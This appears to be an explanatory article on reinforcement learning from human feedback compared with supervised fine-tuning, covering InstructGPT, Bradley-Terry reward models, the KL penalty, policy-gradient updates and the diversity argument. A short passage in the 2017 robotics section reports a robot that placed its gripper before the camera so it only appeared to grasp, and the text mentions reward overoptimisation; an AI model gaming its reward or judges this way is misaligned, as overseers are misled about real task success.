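# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a substitute for labelled answers

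## Labelled answers, rankings and the problem of instruction following

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare several answers to the same request and mark which ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any answer. The language model then produces new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An older and simpler method is to train the model to reproduce good answers written by people. Much of the argument about RLHF concerns whether training on good enough written answers could achieve the same results.

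RLHF replaces the labelled target, a stored answer that the model must reproduce for a given prompt, with human rankings. A ranking is a human label, just as a written answer is, so RLHF still requires human labour.

### What a pretrained model does with an instruction

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. This makes it good at continuing documents. It continues an instruction as it would the opening of any other document, and many documents that open with an instruction never carry it out.

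OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that introduced the company's InstructGPT models, includes the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, the pretrained model from which OpenAI built InstructGPT, continued with four more requests of the same kind, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, since a line like that could easily come from a list of exercises. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation in Axios's *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

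*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the post, gives more examples. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. Asked what a certain list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour but did not select among the outputs, and they note that GPT-3 answered the code question about half the time. A pretrained model may well do what the user asks, but not reliably, because an answer is only one of several plausible continuations. According to Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a pretrained model may also follow a question with further questions, or with a remark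 that the question is important.

A pretrained model often already has the ability to answer a request. GPT-3 does noticeably better when the user puts a few worked examples before the request. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's output to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to that of GPT-3 with such examples 71% of the time, so some of the gap came from how GPT-3 was prompted. OpenAI says that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, and that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

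### One prompt by two routes

Take the moon-landing prompt and suppose a developer wants the model to answer it.

The direct route is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A person writes an answer that shows the wanted behaviour, which makes it a demonstration. Yang, in *Post-training*, a lecture for Stanford's course on natural language processing, has one for this very prompt: a giant rocket takes astronauts to the moon, they walk around exploring, and they come home with moon rocks to show everyone. Training then goes on exactly as in pretraining, with next-token prediction, except that the text is now a collection of prompts and their demonstrations. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the demonstration and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. SFT adjusts $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

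$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term is the penalty for one token. The demonstration begins with the word "A". If the model assigns that word a probability of 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9; at a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.7. Training raises the probability of each token in the answer. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the rule that picks the next action. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

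In RLHF, the developer has a model (usually one that has already been through SFT) write several answers to the moon-landing prompt, and a person ranks them. Suppose one answer describes the rocket and the moon rocks, another is the single sentence InstructGPT wrote about people who went to the moon and sent back pictures so that everyone could see, and the third is GPT-3's list of further requests. The list presumably comes last. The labeller has to choose between the other two, and two labellers might choose differently. A comparison is a judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another, so a ranking of three answers contains three comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rank between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 comparisons per prompt.

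The reward model learns from the comparisons. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score, and training pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. The language model can then train on prompts for which nobody has written or ranked answers. It samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (in this case PPO, proximal policy optimisation) shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. A KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the SFT model, is subtracted from the score.

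Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning stage, the last set "without any human labels". If the moon-landing prompt was in that last set, nobody would have written or ranked an answer to it. The rankings still added to the total human work, because the contractors first wrote the demonstrations and then ranked answers for a larger set of prompts.

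### Requests with no right answer to store

Some requests, such as labelling a film review as positive or negative, have one correct answer that a developer can store. Labellers classed only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers as classification or question answering, and about 57% as open-ended generation or brainstorming. An example of open-ended generation in the paper is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home.

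The prompt for a story about a bear and a seal has no single correct answer. Yang lists this problem among the limitations of fine-tuning on written answers, using the example of a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper. The moon-landing prompt looks more factual but has the same problem. The Stanford answer is about a rocket and rocks, and InstructGPT's is about pictures. They share hardly any content beyond the trip itself, yet either would suit a six-year-old. A stored answer to such a prompt is one sample from a large set of acceptable answers.

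Written answers can still be useful for open-ended requests. A person can write a good bear story, and a model trained on many good stories may learn what they have in common. The claim that SFT wrongly penalises every other good phrasing is a separate, disputed argument. But open-endedness does rule out the simplest kind of automatic marking, where a program accepts only an answer that matches the one on file.

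### Behaviour that people could judge but not demonstrate

The modern form of the method comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognize the desired behaviour but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. Imitation requires demonstrations, and a person cannot easily show a robot with many joints and a very non-human body how to move. The usual alternative in reinforcement learning is to write a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour. For a task like scrambling an egg, it is hard to know what the formula should contain, and an agent can score well on a rough one without doing what anybody wanted.

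Their system ran three processes at the same time. The policy acted in the simulator, and reinforcement learning trained it to behave in ways that a learned reward function scored highly. A person viewed pairs of video clips of that behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to judge. The system kept refitting the reward function to all the choices made so far. The same scheme applies to text if the prompt replaces the agent's observations, tokens replace actions and a whole answer replaces a clip.

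In the result that people remember, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), calls the backflip "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The team also spent two hours writing a reward function for it by hand and got a less elegant flip. The researchers judged the backflips themselves, but the judges on the standard tasks were mostly contractors, who worked from a one- or two-sentence description and needed three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were less consistent, and in Qbert the agent never learned to beat the first level.

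Two failures from this work bear on later research. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the task. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. In the other case, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it in the video that the person judged.

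The strongest argument for comparisons in 2017 was that nobody could demonstrate the behaviour. That argument doesn't apply to a text request such as explaining the moon landing to a child, which most adults can do. For requests like this, the case for comparisons has to rest on cost, or on people being able to recognise a better answer than they would write themselves.

Rankings are plausibly cheaper to collect than written answers, within limits. Writing a decent story takes longer than saying which of two is better, and Yang names the expense of collecting written answers as the obvious limitation of SFT. Christiano and colleagues also found it much easier for people to be consistent about which clip was better than about what score a clip deserved. Similarly, it is hard to say whether a mediocre news summary deserves a 3.2 or a 4.1. But ranking nine answers means reading all nine, and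 Yang still calls RLHF "data expensive". Ouyang and colleagues doubt that comparisons are always the most efficient form of feedback, and suggest that labellers could instead edit the model's answer or write a critique of it.

Much of the saving comes from the reward model. Christiano and colleagues and Goldberg both point out that having a person score every attempt during reinforcement learning would be prohibitively expensive. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, which used a learned reward, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

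### Two choices that often change together

SFT and RLHF differ in both their data and their training method. SFT uses written answers and trains by imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce stored answers. RLHF uses comparisons and trains by reinforcement, in which the model produces its own answers and learns from their scores. A developer can use either training method with either kind of data.

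| | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Written answers** | SFT on demonstrations | Scoring the model's own answer against a reference answer |
| **Comparisons** | SFT on the preferred answer from each comparison | RLHF with a reward model |

In 2023, Goldberg proposed a version of the method in the top right cell. The developer uses the human-written answer only as a reference for marking. The model writes its own answer, and a second, text-comparison model judges whether it agrees with the reference. This would work well for a question about the population of Israel. It would work less well for the moon landing, because an answer about pictures does not mean the same as a reference answer about rocks, and a strict marker would fail it.

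Ouyang and colleagues mention the method in the bottom left cell as something one could try, calling it behaviour cloning on a subset of the comparison data. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Yang presents as removing the "RL" from RLHF, is a similar but better-known method. It trains directly on stored pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model, and the model does not have to generate anything during training. DPO is nearer to imitation than to reinforcement, though it isn't pure imitation because it also uses the rejected answer.

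Comparing an SFT model with an RLHF model moves diagonally across this table, because both the data and the training method change. In InstructGPT, the SFT model learned from demonstrations by imitation. The RLHF model had the same start, followed by comparisons on a further set of prompts and then reinforcement learning. If people prefer the RLHF model's answers, the reason could be that comparisons carry information that demonstrations lack, that a model learns more from its own attempts than from somebody else's text, or that the RLHF model received more human judgement. A reader who commented under Goldberg's essay suspected that training on preferences might be what copes with many valid answers, with or without reinforcement learning. To find out whether the benefit of RLHF comes from the data, the training method or both, an experimenter has to hold one fixed while changing the other.

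## How a ranking becomes a reward for prompts that have no answer

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage had no human answers or rankings for its prompts, so the training signal came from the reward model. RLHF therefore depends on converting judgements of the form "this answer is better than that one" into a number that is still meaningful for an answer no person has read.

### From a ranking to comparisons

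An InstructGPT labeller saw one prompt with $K$ answers, where $K$ was between four and nine. The labeller gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7, noted faults such as ignoring the instruction, and then put all the answers in order. Ordering $K$ answers gives $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, or 6 to 36 per prompt. Showing the answers together also means the labeller reads the prompt only once. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an earlier OpenAI project, had people pick the best of four continuations partly for this reason.

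Most of the answers that InstructGPT's labellers ranked came from SFT models, and some came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues usually had only one labeller judge each comparison. Where they measured agreement between labellers, it was about 73%. The researchers encouraged labellers to tie answers of similar quality, then dropped the ties before training the reward model. Christiano and colleagues had kept ties in their robot and Atari work, counting a tie as half a vote for each clip.

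### The Bradley-Terry model and the loss

To get from comparisons to scores, the reward model needs an assumption about how quality produces choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. Every item has a hidden strength, and the probability that a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ is $i$'s strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on RLHF, writes each strength as the exponential of a score, because a strength must be positive and a neural network naturally outputs any real number. For two answers to a prompt $x$, this gives

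$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ leads to the second form, in which only the difference between the scores appears. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

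Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the one that lost, the loss for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores two answers to the moon-landing prompt, giving 1.2 to the one about pictures and 0.2 to the one about a rocket and moon rocks. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the pictures 73% of the time. If the labeller prefers the pictures, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the labeller prefers the rocket, the loss is 1.31, and the correction is also larger because the slope of the loss with respect to the score gap is 0.73 in size, compared with 0.27 when the labeller prefers the pictures.

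The size of the gap between two scores depends on how much labellers disagree. If 73 out of 100 labellers preferred the pictures, the total loss would be smallest with the two scores about 1 apart. If they split evenly, it would be smallest with equal scores. InstructGPT mostly had one judgement per comparison, so its reward model could learn the size of these gaps only from patterns across many similar prompts and answers.

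The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer outputs one number, usually taken at the answer's final token, instead of a probability for every possible next token. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion, because training a reward model that large could be unstable. The 36 comparisons from one ranking of nine answers are highly correlated, and each answer appears in eight of them. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by keeping all the comparisons from one prompt in the same training step and averaging over them.

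Lambert calls Bradley-Terry "a useful approximation, not a law of nature." As the gap between two scores grows, the formula predicts that people will almost never choose the worse answer, but people misclick and lose concentration however obvious the choice is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. The basic loss also ignores how strongly someone held a preference. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin that pushed the scores further apart when the annotator's ratings were further apart. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvements were diminishing at scale. Other reward models use the Plackett-Luce model, which gives a probability to a full ranking and reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are only two answers.

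### A score with no zero point

Adding 5 to both moon-landing scores makes them 6.2 and 5.2. The difference is still 1, so the predicted preference is still 73% and the loss is unchanged. Therefore, no amount of comparison data can determine which pair of scores is right.

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt, and shows that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. Because the labellers only compared answers to the same prompt, a score of 1.2 for an explanation of the moon landing and 0.7 for a story about a bear and a seal doesn't mean that the explanation is better than the story.

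Developers choose the zero point of the reward scores by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. The unit is less arbitrary, because a gap of 1 always means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring response. Doubling scores of 1.2 and 0.2 to 2.4 and 0.4 would therefore raise the predicted preference to 88%. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to a variance of 1 as well as shifting them. Rescaling has the same effect on the policy's objective as changing the weight of the KL penalty.

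### Training on an answer the model has just written

Once the reward model is ready, its parameters stay fixed while the policy trains. Ouyang and colleagues set this up as a bandit problem, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which the learner makes one choice, receives one reward and starts again. Here the choice is a complete answer to one prompt, and the reward is the reward model's score for that answer minus the KL penalty.

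InstructGPT went through 256,000 rounds, in batches of 512. With some 31,000 prompts, that comes to about eight sampled answers per prompt.

The reward after the penalty is

$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, which is the SFT model for InstructGPT, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, which Ouyang and colleagues set to 0.02. Suppose the answer about pictures scores 1.2 and is 40 tokens long, and the policy gives each token a probability 1.28 times as high as the SFT model did. The logarithm of the ratio for the whole answer is then about 10, so the penalty is 0.2 and the reward falls from 1.2 to 1.0. If an answer has become less likely than it was under the SFT model, the penalty is negative and raises the reward slightly. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm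 of the ratio equals the KL divergence between the two models, so the average penalty is never negative.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy. Without the penalty, the policy is more prone to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while people's opinion of the answers falls. In Ziegler and colleagues' work, labellers judged only whether a continuation was, for example, positive and happy, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

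How does a score change the model's parameters? In SFT the text is fixed, so the training program can calculate directly how each parameter affects the probability of every token. In reinforcement learning the policy produces the text by random draws, and no smooth path leads back from the score through those draws to the parameters. The oldest solution is an algorithm called REINFORCE. In the version for language models in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the update follows

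$$\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The baseline $b(x)$ is roughly the reward the policy usually gets on this prompt. The sum on the right is the one that SFT maximises, so a reinforcement step amounts to an SFT step on text the policy wrote itself, multiplied by a weight that can be negative. With a baseline of 0.6, the answer about pictures has a weight of $1.0 - 0.6 = 0.4$ and becomes more likely. An answer whose reward is 0.2 has a weight of $-0.4$ and becomes less likely. SFT has no equivalent of a negative weight, because it treats every stored answer as something to copy.

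The baseline also makes the missing zero point irrelevant. Adding 5 to every score raises the baseline by 5, so the weights stay the same. PPO, which InstructGPT used, is related to REINFORCE but limits how much a single batch can change the probability of any token. It gets its baseline from an additional network called the value function.

### Which words earned the score

The reward model scores only complete answers. Suppose the policy explains the moon landing in three sentences, two good and one claiming that the astronauts met people living there. The reward model gives the answer a low score, and the weight in the REINFORCE update is $-0.4$. This weight applies to every token, so the update makes the two good sentences less likely along with the false one. Working out which parts of an answer raised or lowered its score is called the credit assignment problem. SFT avoids it because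 each token in a stored answer is a separate target with its own penalty.

Training works anyway because it averages over many answers. The people on the moon appear mostly in answers that score below the baseline, so the model learns to leave them out. A harmless word like "rocket" appears in good and bad answers alike, so most of the increases and decreases in its probability cancel out. This takes a lot of samples, and if a fault nearly always occurs next to a harmless phrase, training will make that phrase less likely too.

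PPO's value function makes it a little clearer which words lowered the score. After each token, it estimates how much reward the finished answer is likely to get. If the estimate drops sharply at the words "met people", PPO can attribute more of the low score to them. InstructGPT's value function started as a copy of the reward model and, like it, learned from scores for whole answers, so this attribution is an estimate. The KL penalty is the only part of the reward that the system calculates for each token.

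Credit assignment is still an open research problem, especially for long answers. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a model that writes a database query with one mistake, a wrong column. A method that gives every token the same weight rewarded the entire query, including the wrong column, because the query did well on its other rewards. The paper proposes running the answer through the model twice, with and without the information used for marking, and concentrating the reward on tokens whose probabilities change. This suits tasks with a reference answer or an explicit requirement to check, which a bear story mostly lacks.

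*Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) lists two ways to get preference scores for parts of an answer: asking people for feedback on individual sentences or, more commonly, inferring token rewards from preferences between whole answers. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) takes the second approach. It splits an answer's score among the sentences, in shares that add up to one, and then among the tokens in each sentence. The whole answer's score still determines whether training makes its sentences more or less likely, so a good sentence in a bad answer still becomes less likely, though by a smaller amount than it would without the split.

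### The policy that the training aims for

For all the complexity of PPO, there is an exact formula for the policy it is trying to reach. The objective is to maximise the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

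and the solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solve the second equation for the score, which gives $r_\phi = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and put that into the objective. The reference policy cancels, and what remains is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$. It is smallest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

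So the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. The table shows this calculation for the moon landing, using invented scores and reference probabilities and assuming that only three answers exist.

| Answer | Score | Reference policy | Optimum, $\beta = 1$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.5$ | Optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ |
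|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures for everyone to see | 1.2 | 30% | 61% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| Rocket and moon rocks | 0.2 | 50% | 37% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| A list of further requests | −2.0 | 20% | 2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Adding the same constant to all three scores would leave the policy unchanged, because $Z(x)$ cancels it. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that two rewards have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They used this formula to build DPO, the method that trains on stored pairs without a separate reward model.

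InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02 is far smaller than any in the table. At that value, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{50}$. The reference policy still matters, because whole answers also differ enormously in how probable they are under it. For two answers of 40 tokens, $e^{50}$ offsets a factor of about 3.5 per token. An answer that scores one point higher can therefore become the more probable one even if the SFT model gave every word a fairly low probability, but not if the SFT model would almost never have written it.

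Real training may stop well short of this optimum. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used an automatic sentiment score as the reward, which let them estimate the best achievable result directly. Their policies still fell significantly short of it after 2 million sampled continuations, and longer training closed most of the gap. InstructGPT used 256,000 samples for a much broader task. Its final version also mixed in next-token prediction on pretraining text to limit drops in performance on public benchmarks, which the formula does not include.

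### Where the human work went

Ouyang and colleagues give the number of training prompts for each stage:

| Stage | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers | Total | What people supplied for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

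The 33,207 rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before ties are removed. Labellers wrote less, however, than the number of demonstrations suggests. They often wrote one general instruction with several example questions and answers, and the team made several training items from it by changing which examples went into the prompt. Half of the demonstrations for labeller-written prompts were 18 tokens or shorter.

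For each of the 31,144 reinforcement prompts, the policy supplied the text and a calculated score took the place of the written answer used in SFT. The score predicted what a labeller would have preferred, based on rankings of other answers, so it replaced labels only in a limited sense. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Deciphered* that SFT imitates behaviour people like, while RLHF tries to infer the objective behind their judgements and then trains the model to pursue it. They note that this assumes a numerical score can express the objective and a neural network can learn the score. If the network generalises badly, the policy trains on wrong scores, and those prompts have no human labels to correct them.

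The procedure also depended on demonstrations. The policy started as a model trained on demonstrations, and that model was also the reference policy in the KL penalty. Most of the answers that people ranked came from models trained the same way. The customers had submitted their prompts to an earlier InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on demonstrations alone.

RLHF can work without first fine-tuning the model on human-written examples. Ziegler and colleagues trained some summarisation models by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, using 60,000 human labels but none of the human-written summaries in the dataset. Those models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of the sentences in their summaries of Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. When the team first fine-tuned the model on the human summaries and then used the same number of labels,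 the figures were 6% and 30%.

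## The argument that a reward model allows many phrasings

People can say the same thing in many ways, but a stored answer records only one of them. This is the basis of what Goldberg, in an April 2023 essay, calls the diversity argument. SFT trains the model to replicate the demonstrator's exact text, so it "punishes" even slight departures, including ones that are just as good. It may also train the model on a phrasing that is hard for it to learn when it could already produce an equally valid one. A reward model can give both phrasings a high score.

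Goldberg himself calls this "a very intuitive argument, but not a very convincing one". He writes that supervised learning seems to work very well in practice and that reinforcement learning is difficult. He puts more weight on other arguments for reinforcement learning, about negative feedback and facts the model doesn't know.

Stiennon and colleagues made this complaint in 2020, before his essay. They objected that the SFT objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses the same contrast to argue for rewarding answers that match a reference answer's meaning.

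Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, put the complaint into mathematics. They rewrite the SFT update as if the model were doing reinforcement learning on its own samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $y^*$ is the stored answer, and $\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]$ equals 1 if the sample matches it exactly and 0 otherwise. A perfect paraphrase therefore gets a reward of 0, the same as nonsense. Dividing by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ gives the rare exact matches more weight, so the average update equals the ordinary SFT update.

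### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose the moon-landing prompt has only three possible answers. A is "People flew to the moon in a rocket", B is "Astronauts rode a rocket to the moon", and C is "People flew to the sun in a rocket". A and B are right, C is wrong, and the stored answer is B. The model starts with probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.6 for C.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out what one SFT step does in a simple setting like this, where the model has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each option. An option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The step raises the target's logit by one minus the target's probability, and lowers every other logit by that option's own probability. A learning rate multiplies all these changes, but it is 1 here to keep the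 arithmetic simple. A's logit therefore changes by −0.3, B's by +0.9 and C's by −0.6.

Reinforcement learning changes the same logits differently. With rewards of 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, the model's average reward at the start is 0.4. Each logit changes by the option's probability times its reward minus that average, or +0.18 for A, +0.06 for B and −0.24 for C.

| | A (right) | B (right, stored) | C (wrong) |
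|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| After one SFT step towards B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| After one reinforcement step | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| RLHF optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The SFT step lowers the probability of A as well as C, as Goldberg's argument implies. C loses more, but only because it started with a higher probability. If A had started at 0.6 and C at 0.3, the same step would have cut the right answer from 0.60 to 0.41 and the wrong one only from 0.30 to 0.28. With much smaller steps, A's probability rises slightly at first because C's falls so quickly, but if training keeps repeating only B, A's probability ends up at zero.

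The last row of the table comes from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The formula multiplies each right answer's starting probability by $e^{1/\beta}$, about 2.7, and then rescales all three probabilities to add up to one. A and B both become more likely, and A remains three times as likely as B. Unlike the single stored answer, the scores distinguish A, which is right, from C, which isn't.

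The 3 to 1 ratio holds at the optimum, but not necessarily during training. After one reinforcement step it is already about 3.4 to 1, because A got the larger push. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a general property of maximising average reward. An answer's push grows with its current probability, so the more likely of two equally good answers pulls further ahead. The KL penalty opposes this, but it has no effect on the first step because the policy and the reference policy are still identical. Stopping a run early can therefore leave the ratio above 3 to 1.

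### Many writers, many phrasings

The example gives SFT a single demonstration. Suppose instead that many people answer the prompt, and 60% of them write A and 40% write B. Each B demonstration still lowers A's logit, but each A demonstration raises it. The average logit changes are +0.3 for A, +0.3 for B and −0.6 for C. One step with these averages takes the probabilities to about 0.47, 0.16 and 0.38. This happens to be close to the RLHF optimum in the table, even though nobody compared or scored any answers.

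Where does this end if training continues? Write $q$ for the distribution of the writers' answers. The average SFT loss is

$$-\sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

where $H(q)$, the entropy of the writers' answers, doesn't depend on the model. The KL term is smallest when $\pi_\theta$ equals $q$, so the best SFT model writes A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time and C never. As a reply to Goldberg's argument this is mathematically sound. The objective has no built-in preference for one phrasing, and the penalty on good alternatives comes from having too few examples of them, or from a model without the capacity to represent the mix.

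Real SFT data is limited, however. InstructGPT's SFT set had one demonstration per prompt, so the model could only learn that an answer can be phrased in different ways by generalising from other prompts. Li and colleagues consider the problem particularly severe in SFT and milder in pretraining, where the datasets are massive. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) argue in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that a model's output narrows after SFT because small datasets lead it to overfit the dominant patterns and neglect rare ones, and because fine-tuning erodes the variety it learned in pretraining.

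The three-answer example treats answers as separate entries in a table, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) examines how learning one response changes the model's belief in another. Training on B may well teach the model that the rocket went to the moon, which would help A against C even though A shares more words with C. That would weaken the phrasing argument for a reward model, but SFT also learns from the writers' mistakes. If 10% of the writers wrote C, the best SFT model would write C 10% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues also raised this objection, and covering more phrasings does not answer it.

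Developers can also soften the penalty without a reward model. Li and colleagues' method, GEM, starts from a rule that takes probability only from the model's most probable answer and stops once the target is on top. In the example, the rule takes from C at first. Once C has fallen to A's level, with B still behind, it takes from both, and in small steps all three answers end at about a third. A keeps far more probability than it would if SFT kept repeating B, but so does C, because the rule uses no information about which alternatives are right.

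### When the scorer slightly prefers one phrasing

The example so far gave A and B exactly equal rewards. A learned reward model will rarely do that. Say it scores A at 1.1, B at 1.0 and C at 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.1 means that people would choose A over B about 52.5% of the time, which is close to indifference. The optimum then depends heavily on $\beta$, the weight of the KL penalty:

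| $\beta$ | A | B | C | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 15% | 34% | 3.3 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 17% | 0.7% | 4.9 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 4% | under 0.1% | 22 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 445 to 1 |

These small values are realistic. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1, and InstructGPT used 0.02. They prove that the optimal policy weights each answer by the share of people who prefer it, raised to the power $1/\beta$. If 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% the other, and the reference policy treats them equally, a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the probability. As an example of harmless variation, they give two synonyms that people like about equally. The optimal policy would still use one of them nearly all the time. This is a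 problem for the diversity argument, which starts from the case of synonyms.

The gap between A and B may not even reflect a real preference. *reWordBench* (2025) describes training reward models with an extra term that penalises differences between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. Ordinary reward-model training has no such term, so a developer has to check that answers with the same meaning get the same score. Slocum and colleagues point out that exaggerating a majority can also do some good. If people disagree only because some of them made mistakes, it filters out the mistakes, as a majority vote would.

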